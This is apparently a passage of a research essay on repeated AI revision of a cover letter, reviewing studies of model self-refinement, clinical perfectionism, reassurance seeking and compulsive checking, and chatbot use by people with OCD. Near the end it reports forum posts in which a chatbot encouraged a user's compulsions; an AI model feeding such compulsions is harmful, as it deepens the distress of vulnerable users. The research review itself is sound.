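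The models also tended to suggest additions, most often using verbs such as "add" and "include", while professional editors looking at the same documents often wanted to remove, replace or rewrite something. Adding text is particularly unhelpful for a letter with a 300-word limit. Gooding and colleagues also asked the models to pick out the good suggestions from their own lists, and none could do so reliably.

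### Why another look adds little

That last result may help explain why vague requests eventually stop helping. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same tasks and let each answer twice. In the second pass, they saw only the question and their first answer, which they could keep or change. One task was to guess the score, from 1 to 10, that a film reviewer had given, and another was to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions.

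On the second attempt, people's average error on the film reviews fell by 18%, and their accuracy in mathematics rose by 6%. All five models did worse on the reviews, by 5% to 29%. Their accuracy in mathematics barely changed, and for most of them a second pass was no better than answering again from scratch.

Tao and colleagues explain this in terms of information. Call the task x, the correct answer y\* and the model's first answer y₁. The model produced y₁ from x and from what it learned in training, and it still has both of these in the second pass. Its first answer therefore contains no evidence about y\* that was missing before, or

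I(y\*; y₁ | x) = 0,

where I is the information that y₁ provides about y\* once x is known. To see what happened in practice, the researchers ran each pass ten times and compared how often the right answer came up. If its share stays at 80%, the gain is zero. If it drops to 40%, the model has lost one bit.

The argument is sound, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the people also received no new information and still improved. A second look can help someone make better use of evidence they already have, and the models that solved more mathematics problems by writing out their steps seem to have done the same. The argument does show that a model cannot get new facts from an old draft by rereading it.

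In another test, the researchers told the models which of their answers were wrong, but not why. Some models then did better than random reshuffling would have, and others did worse. So when the applicant in version B writes only "still not right", the complaint may not help much, even if it is true. These tasks all had a correct answer and involved no prose, and most of the models were from 2024, although tests with two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

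### Which texts settle and which decay

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because the models had different tasks. A short text stabilizes when the request is for general polish and the model may leave good sentences alone. A long document deteriorates when a model repeatedly restructures it and nobody checks the result. Between these cases, some texts never fully stabilize because the request keeps requiring changes.

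Targeted requests can have either effect, depending on whether they set a condition to meet or a direction to move in. "Cut this to 300 words" and "Use the charity's new name" set conditions, and the job is done once the letter meets them. We can infer very little about such requests from the falling curve. The main risk is that the model also changes something else, as it did in the student essays.

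"Make it more surprising" and "make it less likely to offend" are both directions, and the second is roughly what the applicant in version C wants. Nobody seems to have tested repeated softening, but the ocean sensors offer a plausible warning. The first round or two may remove a phrase that was too sharp. After that, the model can only make the letter milder by removing useful content, such as a confident claim or a plain account of why the applicant left their last job. The letter could keep changing for twenty rounds, and those changes would not be evidence that it was still getting better.

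Regeneration should not converge on a stable text either, since the model doesn't work from the previous draft. A user who regenerates a text twenty times gets twenty separate attempts. One of them may well be better than the first, but there is no reason to expect the last to be the best.

None of these experiments fully reproduces an ordinary chat, where the model sees the whole conversation. Seeing it should help the model keep to the purpose of the letter, but may also distract it. Javaji and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which models did 39% worse, on average, when a task took several turns than when it took one. It is not yet clear how these two effects combine over twenty revisions of a letter.

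A text that a model has stopped changing isn't necessarily good, either. A different model or instruction can lead to more changes. GPT-5.5 might return a letter unchanged when a friend who works at the charity could see at once that the second paragraph is about the wrong programme.

### What an assistant can truthfully tell the user

An assistant can base most of what it tells a user about round twenty on the drafts. In version B, it can report that three phrases differ from the previous draft and that none of them adds anything. It can say that more general polishing will probably produce similar changes, and that a new fact, a reader's comment or a sentence the applicant dislikes would give it more to work with. It should not tell the applicant that research has shown a twentieth revision to be useless, because the research on polishing does not come close to showing this and mostly concerns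 other kinds of text.

Sometimes the drafts do not settle, and the twentieth still differs from the nineteenth in every paragraph. The assistant can report that too. If comparing the two shows that it is now replacing one acceptable version with another, it might add that. When the applicant keeps returning to the fourth draft, the assistant can point out what that draft has that the later ones lack, which may just be the applicant's own wording.

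The risk of damage also matters more in late rounds, when the text has little room left to improve. An assistant that has just revised a letter can list the names, dates and figures it has compared with the earlier draft. In version A, the most useful report on the twentieth round would be that the charity's new name now appears in both places and nothing else has changed. A program that compares the two drafts character by character can confirm this.

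In version C, the assistant can put the eighth draft next to the twentieth and show what the softening has removed. Perhaps the applicant "ran the night shelter's rota for a year" in the eighth draft but "had the opportunity to support" it in the twentieth. The applicant may still prefer the milder sentence, but they will know that it leaves out what they did and for how long.

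## Clinical perfectionism

An applicant may see that the twentieth draft of a letter is no better than the fourth and still feel unable to send it. Clinical perfectionism is one possible reason. *Clinical perfectionism* (Shafran, Cooper and Fairburn, 2002) defines it as the "overdependence of self-evaluation on the determined pursuit (and achievement)" of demanding standards that people set for themselves. They do this in at least one part of life that matters to them, even when it harms them.

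The idea of clinical perfectionism grew out of work with patients who had eating disorders. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Eating Disorders* (Murphy, Straebler and colleagues, 2010) describes the two problems as similar. People with an eating disorder judge their worth largely by their weight and shape, while people with clinical perfectionism judge it by how hard they work and how well they do. Psychologists regard clinical perfectionism as a process rather than a diagnosis. It can occur on its own or alongside many disorders, including depression, anxiety disorders and eating disorders.

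### The cycle, applied to a letter

Shafran and her colleagues also proposed a model of what keeps clinical perfectionism going. *Overcoming Perfectionism* (Kothari, Egan and colleagues, 2016), the plan for a trial of online therapy, summarises the model. Suppose the applicant in version B has clinical perfectionism.

The cycle starts with the applicant's self-worth, which depends almost entirely on doing well at work. To them, a rejection would mean that they are a failure, not just that they sent a weak letter or met a stronger candidate. In an interview study described by the National Elf Service, a website about health research, one participant said, "if I haven't got something right then I'm a bit of a worthless person".

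With so much at stake, the applicant adopts rigid rules, often worded as "must" or "should", such as "every sentence must impress the reader". They also judge the result as all or nothing, so they consider a letter with one clumsy phrase a failure.

Their assessment of the letter is biased too. They look for faults and discount what went well, so they remember the awkward clause in the second paragraph and forget that the assistant found the rest clear. Murphy and colleagues point out that people who keep checking their performance get skewed information because they pay selective attention to failure. The letter may therefore seem to have more faults on the twentieth reading than on the first, even if it has improved.

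The applicant responds by checking more and working more thoroughly, or by avoiding the task. Asking an assistant for another draft can do both, since it feels like careful work and delays sending the letter. James and Rimes (2017), in *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy Versus Pure Cognitive Behavioural Self-Help for Perfectionism*, call such responses counter-productive because they tire people out and take time away from other tasks. Avoidance also leaves the fear of failing unchanged, because the applicant can't find out how good their letters are until they send one.

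If the letter still seems flawed at the end of the afternoon, the applicant blames themselves. They may decide that a competent person would have finished by lunchtime. This lowers their opinion of themselves, which makes the next letter matter even more.

Success doesn't necessarily help, because according to the model, people who meet a standard often decide afterwards that it was too easy. An applicant who gets an interview may conclude that the charity was short of candidates, and that a letter for a better job would have to be better. This is the least certain step of the model. James and Rimes report experimental evidence that perfectionism plays a role in how high people set their standards before a task, but mixed findings on what they do after succeeding or failing.

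If the model is right, a better draft may not end the requests, because the applicant will judge it by the same rules and with the same bias. The letter may still have a real fault.

### High standards, other people's standards and OCD

According to *A randomised controlled trial of cognitive-behaviour therapy for clinical perfectionism* (Riley, Lee and colleagues, 2007), whether someone who works hard for high standards is a clinical perfectionist depends on how falling short affects their opinion of themselves. Two researchers might each revise a grant application twenty times and have it rejected. One is disappointed and sends the proposal elsewhere, while the other takes the rejection as proof of being a fraud. Their conversations with an assistant could have been identical before they applied.

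Other psychologists define perfectionism more broadly. *The relationships between perfectionism, pathological worry and generalised anxiety disorder* (Handley, Egan and colleagues, 2014) describes the two most common schemes. Randy Frost's questionnaire measures six things: concern over mistakes, personal standards, doubts about one's actions, parents' expectations, parents' criticism, and organisation. Paul Hewitt and Gordon Flett's measures three kinds of perfectionism. Self-oriented perfectionists demand perfection of themselves, other-oriented perfectionists demand it of other people, and socially prescribed perfectionists believe that others demand it of them.

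An applicant who is sure that the charity will bin any letter with a flaw fits the last of these descriptions better than the 2002 definition, which concerns standards people impose on themselves. Hewitt, Flett and three colleagues objected to the definition on these grounds in *Perfectionism is multidimensional*, arguing that any account of perfectionism should include relations with other people. Riley and colleagues agreed that the other forms can cause clinical problems, but defended the narrower idea as a way to find out what keeps one particular problem going, so that a short treatment could target it. *Coming of age* (2023), a review of the model's first 21 years, describes the model as still controversial, and *Feedback systems as interferers in perfectionism* notes that no single definition or measure is generally accepted.

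Clinical perfectionism also differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), although both can involve a lot of checking. People with OCD have recurrent, unwanted thoughts, perhaps that they have written something obscene in the letter without noticing, and they repeat certain acts to relieve the distress or prevent the feared event. They often know the fear is unreasonable. Someone with clinical perfectionism is usually checking whether the work is good enough, and thinks the standard is worth meeting. Two of the twenty participants in Riley's trial had both problems.

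### Is any perfectionism healthy?

Psychologists used to distinguish adaptive perfectionism, which helps people achieve things, from maladaptive perfectionism, which makes them miserable. The distinction has some statistical support. *Relationship between perfectionism and self-esteem in adults* pooled 83 articles covering 32,304 people. Perfectionistic concerns, such as fear of mistakes, correlated with lower self-esteem (−0.42), while perfectionistic strivings, such as setting high goals, were almost unrelated to it (0.06). The second result gives little reason to think that striving either improves self-esteem or does it much harm.

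Critics reply that no form of perfectionism is truly adaptive. *Efficacy of Internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy for reducing perfectionistic strivings* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) takes this view and contrasts perfectionism with "excellencism", a flexible pursuit of high but realistic standards. An excellencist can be content with a very good letter, whereas a perfectionist wants one without flaws.

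Some evidence from people who had sought help supports the critics. Handley and colleagues studied adults with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition whose main feature is excessive worry, who were about to start treatment for perfectionism. Those with higher personal standards, the supposedly healthy part of Frost's scheme, worried more, even after the researchers allowed for gender, depression and concern over mistakes. The researchers had expected personal standards to be unrelated to worry. But the analysis covered only 34 people, all with an anxiety disorder and raised perfectionism, so it is weak evidence about ambitious people in general.

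Whether perfectionism can be healthy depends partly on how the word is defined. Some of it is healthy if the term includes wanting to do very well, but perhaps none is if it applies only to people who can't accept anything less than flawless work. The factual question is whether someone can demand flawlessness without harsh self-criticism when they fall short. Questionnaires are not well suited to answering that, because an item such as "I set higher goals than most people" is true of both excellencists and perfectionists. An assistant should not treat a user's ambition for a letter as a symptom.

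### How psychologists measure it

The Clinical Perfectionism Questionnaire has 12 items about the past month, which people answer on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "all of the time". One item is "Have you pushed yourself really hard to meet your goals?" Another is about feeling a failure as a person for not meeting one's goals, and a third is about raising one's standards. Plenty of contented, hard-working people would agree with the item about pushing themselves, but the item about failure is much closer to the definition of clinical perfectionism.

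The questionnaire has some weaknesses. In *The relationship between clinical perfectionism and nonsuicidal self-injury*, Duncan-Plummer, Hasking and colleagues (2023) left out two reverse-scored items on the advice of earlier researchers. Riley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the questionnaire and a structured interview on the same subject, so the two methods would often rank people differently.

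People with high scores do tend to have other problems. Among Handley's anxious participants, the scores accounted for 18% of the variation in worry after adjusting for gender, and 9% after also adjusting for depression. In Duncan-Plummer and colleagues' survey of 514 Australian students, those with higher scores had lower self-esteem and were more likely to have a history of self-injury. Both studies measured everything at one point in time, so they can't show that perfectionism came first.

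Many treatment studies use Frost's concern over mistakes scale instead, which runs from 9 to 45. Its items include "If I fail at work/school, I am a failure as a person". Researchers have not settled on a score that marks a problem. James and Rimes admitted people who scored 22 or more, Oh and colleagues required 25 for a trial in Korea, and Kothari and colleagues required 29 for one in Britain.

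All these instruments rely on people's own reports of how they feel about their work and themselves, usually over several weeks. An assistant helping with a cover letter sees only what the applicant typed in an afternoon. It can count the requests, but it can't know how the applicant would answer the item about failure unless they bring it up.

### Behavioural experiments

The standard treatment is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In the version that Riley and colleagues tested, patient and therapist first work out how the patient's cycle operates. The patient then tries different behaviour, learns to question rigid rules and self-criticism, and builds up other sources of self-worth. Murphy and colleagues describe a pie chart in which patients draw how much each part of life contributes to their opinion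 of themselves. If achievement fills most of the chart, the patient takes up friendships or interests that could come to fill more of it.

The part most relevant to repeated revision is the behavioural experiment, in which a patient tests a belief by acting against it and recording what happens. Riley and colleagues give the example of comparing the effects of repeated and occasional checking. Someone might believe that any email they check fewer than five times will contain a mistake that makes colleagues think less of them. They write down this prediction and how strongly they believe it. Then they check some routine emails five times and others once, send them all, and record the errors, the replies, the time spent and their anxiety. The patient and therapist compare these results with the prediction. A patient could test handing in a piece of work after fewer checks in the same way.

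The prediction needs to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "my manager will send it back" rather than "it will go badly", which fits almost any result. Patients can also survey people they respect, for instance by asking how often they reread a letter before posting it. Learning that most of them reread it once or twice may not change how the patient feels, but it does test the belief that every competent person rereads it ten times.

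A job application makes a poor first experiment because the answer may take weeks and most applicants get rejected whatever their letter is like. A rejection after checking the letter only once would seem to confirm the fear. The applicant could learn more by predicting that two friends will prefer the twentieth draft to the fourth, then showing them both without saying which is which.

### How well the treatment works

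Riley and colleagues ran an early test of the full treatment, ten 50-minute sessions, with 20 people, 18 of them women. They randomly assigned ten to start therapy immediately and ten to wait eight weeks. With one outlier excluded, the average score on the perfectionism interview fell from 46.9 to 25.2 in the treated group and from 57.9 to 53.4 in the waiting group. The waiting group then had the therapy too. After treatment, 15 of the 20 scored at least two standard deviations below the whole group's starting average, and the improvement lasted through the final check at 16 weeks. The number with an anxiety disorder or major depression fell from ten to five.

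These are large changes, but the trial was tiny and Riley treated every patient herself. Comparing treatment with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the specific techniques from the effect of ten sessions with any attentive therapist. The treated and waiting groups did not differ significantly on the broader questionnaires by Frost and by Hewitt and Flett.

Later trials tested an online version of the treatment. *Guided Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Perfectionism* (Rozental, Shafran and colleagues, 2018) followed up two trials of an eight-part course with written feedback from a guide, one with 156 people in Sweden and one with 120 in Britain. Among the people who took the course and answered the follow-up questions, 59% in Sweden had recovered after a year and 43% in Britain after six months. Many did not answer, and if none of them had recovered, the shares would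 be 37% and 24%. By then neither trial had an untreated group for comparison.

An unguided course can also work in the short run. Oh and colleagues assigned 101 people in Korea to a five-week online programme or a waiting list. Concern over mistakes ended 0.65 standard deviations lower in the programme group, a medium-sized difference, but 39 people did not complete the final questionnaires. A self-help book may also be enough. Bowers, Levin and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of self-help acceptance and commitment therapy*, gave 110 students one of two self-help books or a place on a waiting list. Both books reduced perfectionism, though neither reduced anxiety or depression. In *Testing Self-Help Interventions for Adults With Clinical Perfectionism* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 114 adults received either a book or online exercises that they could choose themselves.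 Results were similar on most measures, but the book reduced self-critical concerns more.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, give similar estimates for the end of treatment. Galloway, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The efficacy of randomised controlled trials of cognitive behaviour therapy for perfectionism*, combined 15 trials with 912 participants. Smith and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic test of the efficacy of cognitive behavioural therapy for perfectionism*, reanalysed 16 trials from that review and two others. The figures show how far the treated groups did better than the comparison groups, in standard deviations:

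| Outcome at the end of treatment | 2022 meta-analysis | 2023 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical perfectionism | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Concern over mistakes | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Personal standards | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Depression | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Anxiety | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Smith and colleagues were much less positive about the treatment as a whole. They found no significant difference between the groups at follow-up, and 27% of participants dropped out, with more dropping out of treatment than of the comparison groups. In *Towards High Standards of Evidence for Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Perfectionism*, Egan, Wade and colleagues (2023) objected that the reanalysis had skipped a systematic search, omitted relevant studies and included too few trials to detect some effects. They also argued that dropping out does not show that people found the treatment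 hard to tolerate. Smith and colleagues replied in *Towards higher standards and improved treatments for perfectionism* that many participants still do not improve reliably or for long.

The short-term benefit looks solid. The lack of a significant difference later is harder to interpret, because trials often treat the waiting group after the first phase, which leaves few fair comparisons. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on targeting perfectionism. Tang, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between perfectionism and treatment outcomes*, followed 1,904 Australians who started an online course for generalised anxiety. Their perfectionism fell by 0.37 to 0.49 standard deviations even though the course did not address it. The study had no comparison group, so some of that fall may have had other causes.

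### What an assistant can borrow

No published trial appears to have tested an assistant that limits revisions. The closest is probably *Artificial intelligence as a virtual coach in a cognitive behavioural intervention* (Johnson, Egan and colleagues, 2024), which gave 85 students a CBT workbook on perfectionism. About half also received suggested questions to ask an AI tool such as ChatGPT. This group completed no more of the workbook and improved no more than the other students, but only 52% of all the students answered the final survey, so the trial could easily have missed a difference. Johnson and colleagues wondered whether some perfectionists saw the AI as one more thing to get right. The workbook also advised students who disliked an answer to ask the AI to regenerate it, a habit that a limit on revisions would restrict.

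An assistant can still take some useful hints from the model. Praise such as "this is an excellent letter" probably won't settle the matter for someone who discounts good news. Checkable facts are harder to dispute, for example "The letter is 290 words long, and the dates match your CV." The assistant can also ask the applicant to say, before the next draft, what would make the letter ready to send. This is reasonable editorial advice for anyone, and it borrows the most practical feature of a behavioural experiment, which is to set the test before seeing the result.

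The treatment itself does not transfer to an AI assistant. Participants in these trials had asked for help with perfectionism, and someone had assessed them and explained what the treatment involved. A patient who sends an email after one check has chosen to do so and has predicted what will happen. If an assistant refuses a twentieth revision, the applicant has made no prediction and learns only that this assistant won't help any more. A therapist can also start with an unimportant email and discuss the result the following week. The assistant is dealing with an application for a real job, and it may never learn whether the applicant sent the letter.

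## Repeated checking and reassurance seeking

The applicant in version C wants to be sure that the letter will offend nobody and keeps asking after the assistant has said it won't, so they may be seeking reassurance rather than a better letter. Reassurance seeking is common in OCD and in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, but other people do it too. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave questionnaires to 53 patients with OCD and 591 university students and staff. One scale measured how many times people ask for the same reassurance, with 2 meaning two or three times and 3 meaning four to six times. The patients averaged 2.4 and the others 1.7, which suggests that asking the same question twice is ordinary behaviour.

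### How relief keeps the question going

The cycle starts when the applicant thinks the line about leaving their last job might sound disloyal, and feels responsible for preventing the harm this could do. They ask the assistant, which replies that the line is fine, and their anxiety drops. A few minutes later the doubt returns, or they have a slightly different one, such as whether the assistant overlooked the word "finally", and they ask again.

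For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. Sixteen of the twenty did so every day. Both groups said the relief was usually brief. One woman felt relieved when her doctor told her she was well, but as soon as she left the consulting room she thought of something else she should have asked.

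People tend to repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling stop, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. So an answer that calms the applicant makes them more likely to ask again the next time they feel anxious, even if it told them nothing new. Reassurance also prevents them from finding out that the feared event would not have happened even without it. If they send the letter after twelve reassurances and nobody complains, they can credit the reassurances.

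Relief can't fully explain why people keep seeking reassurance. All ten people with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did, and the rest kept asking anyway.

### Removing a doubt or meeting a standard

Clinical perfectionism can lead to just as many requests, but perfectionists want the letter to meet a standard, while people who seek reassurance want to be rid of a doubt. "Nothing here is likely to offend" would comfort the applicant in version C for a while, but it would mean little to a perfectionist in version B, who wants the letter to be excellent.

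The two can be hard to separate. The belief questionnaire that Haciomeroglu used measures perfectionism and the need for certainty on a single scale. Checking can also produce a feeling much like the perfectionist's complaint. *Not just right experiences as ironic result of perseverative checking* reports two experiments in which repeated checking increased people's sense that something was "not just right", with a medium-sized effect. An applicant who first wondered whether one phrase was rude may end up writing "still not right", like the applicant in version B.

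### The question hidden in a revision request

Most of the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed asked for reassurance directly, but some disguised the request. When one woman with OCD was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would call someone in to see a tap "doing something really weird". Once they had looked, she would say it had stopped and walk away. She had not asked whether the taps were off, but someone else had now seen them last, "so it's not my fault".

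A request like "Can you soften the second paragraph?" can work the same way. An assistant would normally just carry out such a specific request, but the applicant may be studying the reply to find out whether the letter is all right now.

Another revision is a poor answer to that question. If the assistant changes a phrase, the applicant may conclude that the old phrase was offensive and that others could be too. If it changes almost nothing, they may wonder whether it checked the text carefully. Just telling them the paragraph is fine at least doesn't suggest that the last version was dangerous.

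The wording of the answer also matters. People with OCD said they listened very carefully to reassurance and watched for signs that the other person was confident and had thought about the question. The applicant has only the assistant's words to examine, so a phrase such as "unlikely to offend" may sound like a warning. Six of the ten people with OCD linked their asking to a need for certainty. An honest editor cannot give the applicant certainty, because some reader could object to almost any sentence.

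Reassurance can also pass some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. Seven of the people with OCD mentioned this, as did two with health anxiety. If the charity takes offence, the applicant can tell themselves that the assistant approved the letter. It is less clear how much this drives people to ask. Haciomeroglu describes an experiment in which people who felt more responsible for a possible harm had a stronger need to check and seek reassurance. But Simply Psychology's *Experimental Investigation of Responsibility, Reassurance & Compulsive Checking in OCD* calls earlier findings on the effects of responsibility mixed.

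### Why checking can make people less sure

People check to feel surer, but experiments suggest that repeated checking makes them less sure. Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, showed this with a gas stove on a computer screen. Healthy volunteers used a mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the six gas rings. They then named the three rings and rated how confident they were in their answer and how vivid and detailed their memory was. Half of them then repeated the task for twenty rounds with different sets of rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Afterward, everyone checked the stove once more and answered the same questions.

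In the first two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, both groups still remembered the rings well. But the group that had kept checking the stove was much less confident in its memory, which had also become less vivid and detailed. The light bulb group showed no such drop. Van den Hout and Kindt worried that the light bulb group had paid attention because of the first test, so they ran a third experiment with 40 people and no first test. The stove group was again less confident.

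Their explanation is that a repeated check becomes familiar, so people rely on a general idea of what they are doing and notice less of what they see. This leaves a fainter memory, which people trust less. Someone who locks the same door every morning may know they locked it today but be unable to picture doing it.

The effect also occurs with a real stove. In *Don't even think about checking*, Radomsky and Alcolado brought 62 students into a laboratory kitchen. Half checked the stove ten times by hand, and the other half sat with their eyes closed and imagined checking it ten times. Before and after this, everyone did one real and one imagined check, then named the knobs they had checked and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

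| Ten checks done | Memory tested | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Check by hand | 89.5 | 54.9 | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| By hand | Imagined check | 79.9 | 83.8 | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Imagined | Check by hand | 84.6 | 90.8 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Imagined | Imagined check | 81.5 | 41.1 | 95.6% | 82.6% |

People's confidence fell only for the kind of check they had repeated, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Their accuracy fell too, but much less.

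Two meta-analyses found that repeated checking reduces confidence in memory more than it reduces accuracy. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) found that confidence fell by 0.89 standard deviations across 28 studies, compared with checking something irrelevant. In the 17 studies that had suitable accuracy data, accuracy fell by 0.34, so the original finding that accuracy holds up was slightly too strong. *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking* (Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi, 2023) pooled data from 2,180 people and found drops of 0.87 in confidence and 0.21 in accuracy, along with signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. More checks were associated with a larger loss of confidence but not of accuracy.

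People can also lose confidence in this way when they repeatedly check their own bodies. Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach (2024), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty*, asked 77 women without eating disorders to inspect six parts of their body in a mirror for nine seconds each. The women then named the part they had checked last and rated how certain they were. Next, 39 of them did 48 more body checks in seven and a half minutes, while the other 38 examined and measured the parts of a toy truck. When everyone repeated the first task, certainty had fallen only in the body-checking group. About 95% of answers were correct overall, and accuracy did not change significantly in either group.

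Low confidence can in turn lead to more checking. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* (Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people had more doubts and stronger urges to check after researchers undermined their confidence in their memory. Together, the two findings suggest that checking and low confidence could plausibly reinforce each other, although each experiment tested only one direction.

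This can happen without an anxiety disorder. Most of these volunteers were healthy, and *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013) reports that using a virtual stove repeatedly, without checking it, also made people trust their memory less. So even a calm applicant might be unsure by the twentieth draft whether they corrected the dates in this version or an earlier one. A break might help, because Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues found in one experiment in *Check, check, double check* (2016) that people's ratings of their memory fell during each checking session but recovered between sessions.

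For people with OCD, some of the distrust may be justified. Dar, Sarna and colleagues (2022) combined 19 studies in *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?* and found that people with OCD did worse than others on tests of memory and perception, but that their confidence was lower still.

These experiments may not apply to version C, for two reasons. First, they measured whether people trusted their memory of the last check, not whether they thought the stove was safe, whereas the applicant doubts how a stranger will react. Second, the volunteers did the checking themselves. Radomsky and Alcolado mention an early experiment in which repeated reassurance from someone else neither lowered people's confidence in their memory nor increased their urge to check or ask again. The evidence that reassurance increases doubt therefore comes mostly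 from interviews, questionnaires and clinical experience, and is weaker than the evidence on checking.

### Has anyone tested rereading or redrafting?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether rereading or redrafting a text makes people less sure of it. The closest is probably *Paradoxical effects of compulsive perseveration*, by Giele, van den Hout and colleagues (2014). They had 165 students say a short sentence, such as "the mug is clean", either once or 5, 10 or 20 times. The more often the students repeated the sentence, the less certain they felt about its meaning. Repeating a four-word sentence is quite different, though, from rereading a whole letter.

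*The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD* describes another experiment, in which people with many or few symptoms of OCD read a fairly complicated text on a screen. They could open four "learning aids", which a pilot study had shown to be useless. Half of each group answered questions along the way and learned whether they had understood. Among those who got no feedback, people with many symptoms opened more aids than people with few, though they understood the text just as well. They seem to have been looking for a sign that they had understood. An applicant who can't tell whether the letter is acceptable may look for a similar sign in another draft.

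People with OCD can also check much more than others without being more accurate. *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* compared 31 patients with 29 healthy volunteers on an image-verification task. The patients checked 48 times on average and the volunteers 26 times. The patients also took about four minutes longer and were slightly less confident, but the two groups were about equally accurate (82% and 80%).

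Redrafting differs from all these tasks because each new draft gives the applicant something they haven't read before, whereas the stove was the same on every round. This might keep them attentive and protect their confidence, or it might give them new phrases to worry about. Researchers could test this by having some people reread their own letter twenty times and others read twenty revisions of theirs, then asking both groups what they had last changed and whether they would send the letter.

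### Reassurance and support

Reassurance may keep the doubt alive, but Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that other people offer support instead of simply refusing to reassure. They define reassurance seeking as turning to someone who may have information about a threat, to feel more certain of being safe from it. Support seeking means turning to someone for encouragement, confidence or help in coping with distress.

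An applicant who asks a friend "Does this sound disloyal?" wants to know whether there is a danger. If the applicant instead writes "I'm scared of sending this", the friend can respond to the fear without examining the sentence again, perhaps by agreeing that applying for jobs is nerve-racking and offering to stay on the phone while the applicant presses "send".

People with OCD said they asked for support only occasionally and not compulsively. They found it helpful, and others gave it gladly. But seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not recall seeking support for their anxiety, even after the interviewer explained the concept with examples. Five of them regarded reassurance as a form of support. A person who needs support may therefore ask for reassurance because it is the only kind of help that occurs to them.

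In treatment, a therapist can help the patient compare two explanations. One is that the letter is dangerous and the applicant must make it safe. The other is that the letter is ordinary and the applicant is worried. Reassurance makes sense only if the first is true, whereas support fits the second. This idea is promising, but twenty interviews can't show that it works, and in 2017 Halldorsson and Salkovskis knew of no published study that had compared reassurance seeking with support seeking.

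### What relatives learn to do

Relatives often become part of the cycle by answering the same question every evening, checking the door themselves or watching while the anxious person checks it. Psychologists call this accommodation. Halldorsson and Salkovskis cite studies suggesting that it may affect how well treatment works, and others linking it to more distress and relationship difficulties among relatives of people with OCD. These links do not show how much harm accommodation does, because relatives may also accommodate more when the symptoms are worse.

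The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what triggers their fear without performing the ritual that usually relieves it. For reassurance seeking, therapists have generally told patients to stop asking and relatives to withhold answers or ignore the question. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare this to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively.

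All twenty people interviewed typically became more fearful when they could not get reassurance. Those with OCD also described feeling angry, frustrated or abandoned. Most kept asking until they got an answer, or asked someone else. This suggests that an abrupt refusal can cause distress and damage trust without stopping the person from seeking reassurance.

Newer approaches reduce accommodation while increasing support. In a pilot study of couples that Halldorsson and Salkovskis describe, partners learned to help in ways the patient would like, without reassurance or rituals. Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD and anxiety, recommends a programme for parents called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions). Parents cut back on accommodation and make more supportive statements, in which they acknowledge that something is hard and express confidence that the child can manage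 it. In Karr's example, a parent says, "I know it's tough to be away from your phone", and then tells the child that they can do it. A parent whose daughter wants her homework checked for the fifth time might say, "I can see you're worried about it, and I know you can hand it in."

Adults can start with small steps. Karr suggests that clients who feel the urge to ask for reassurance set a timer for five minutes and wait, then gradually lengthen the delay. They can also answer the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". As in the behavioural experiments for perfectionism, clients know what they are trying to do and why.

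Even treatment with a therapist does not help everyone. Radomsky and Alcolado cite a comparison in which 41% of patients did not respond to exposure and response prevention, and 33% did not respond to cognitive behavioural therapy. An assistant that suddenly refuses to discuss the letter withholds reassurance without providing the rest of the treatment.

### Chatbots and OCD

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) studied how people with OCD describe their use of AI. Barkhuff searched a Reddit forum about the disorder for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 posts, most of them from 2025. In 35 posts, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using it. In 31, they described using AI for compulsions, which included seeking reassurance, confessing and getting it to make decisions. Some posts belonged to more than one category.

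Several had moved these habits from people to a chatbot. One wrote that friends probably thought they had improved, because they had stopped "annoying them" with questions. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than a search engine because it could address the specifics of any worry. (Barkhuff reworded all the quotations to protect the writers' privacy.)

The experiences described in the posts varied. One person wrote that reassurance from AI always helped them out of a spiral of worry, while another had felt more anxious since starting to use AI and wondered whether it was the cause. One reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, and another that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

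Barkhuff concludes that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD. The posts make this plausible but can't establish it, because people post on such a forum when something is bothering them, and one researcher did all the coding. The study can't show how common these experiences are among people with OCD, or whether those who use a chatbot end up worse off than if they had kept asking their parents.

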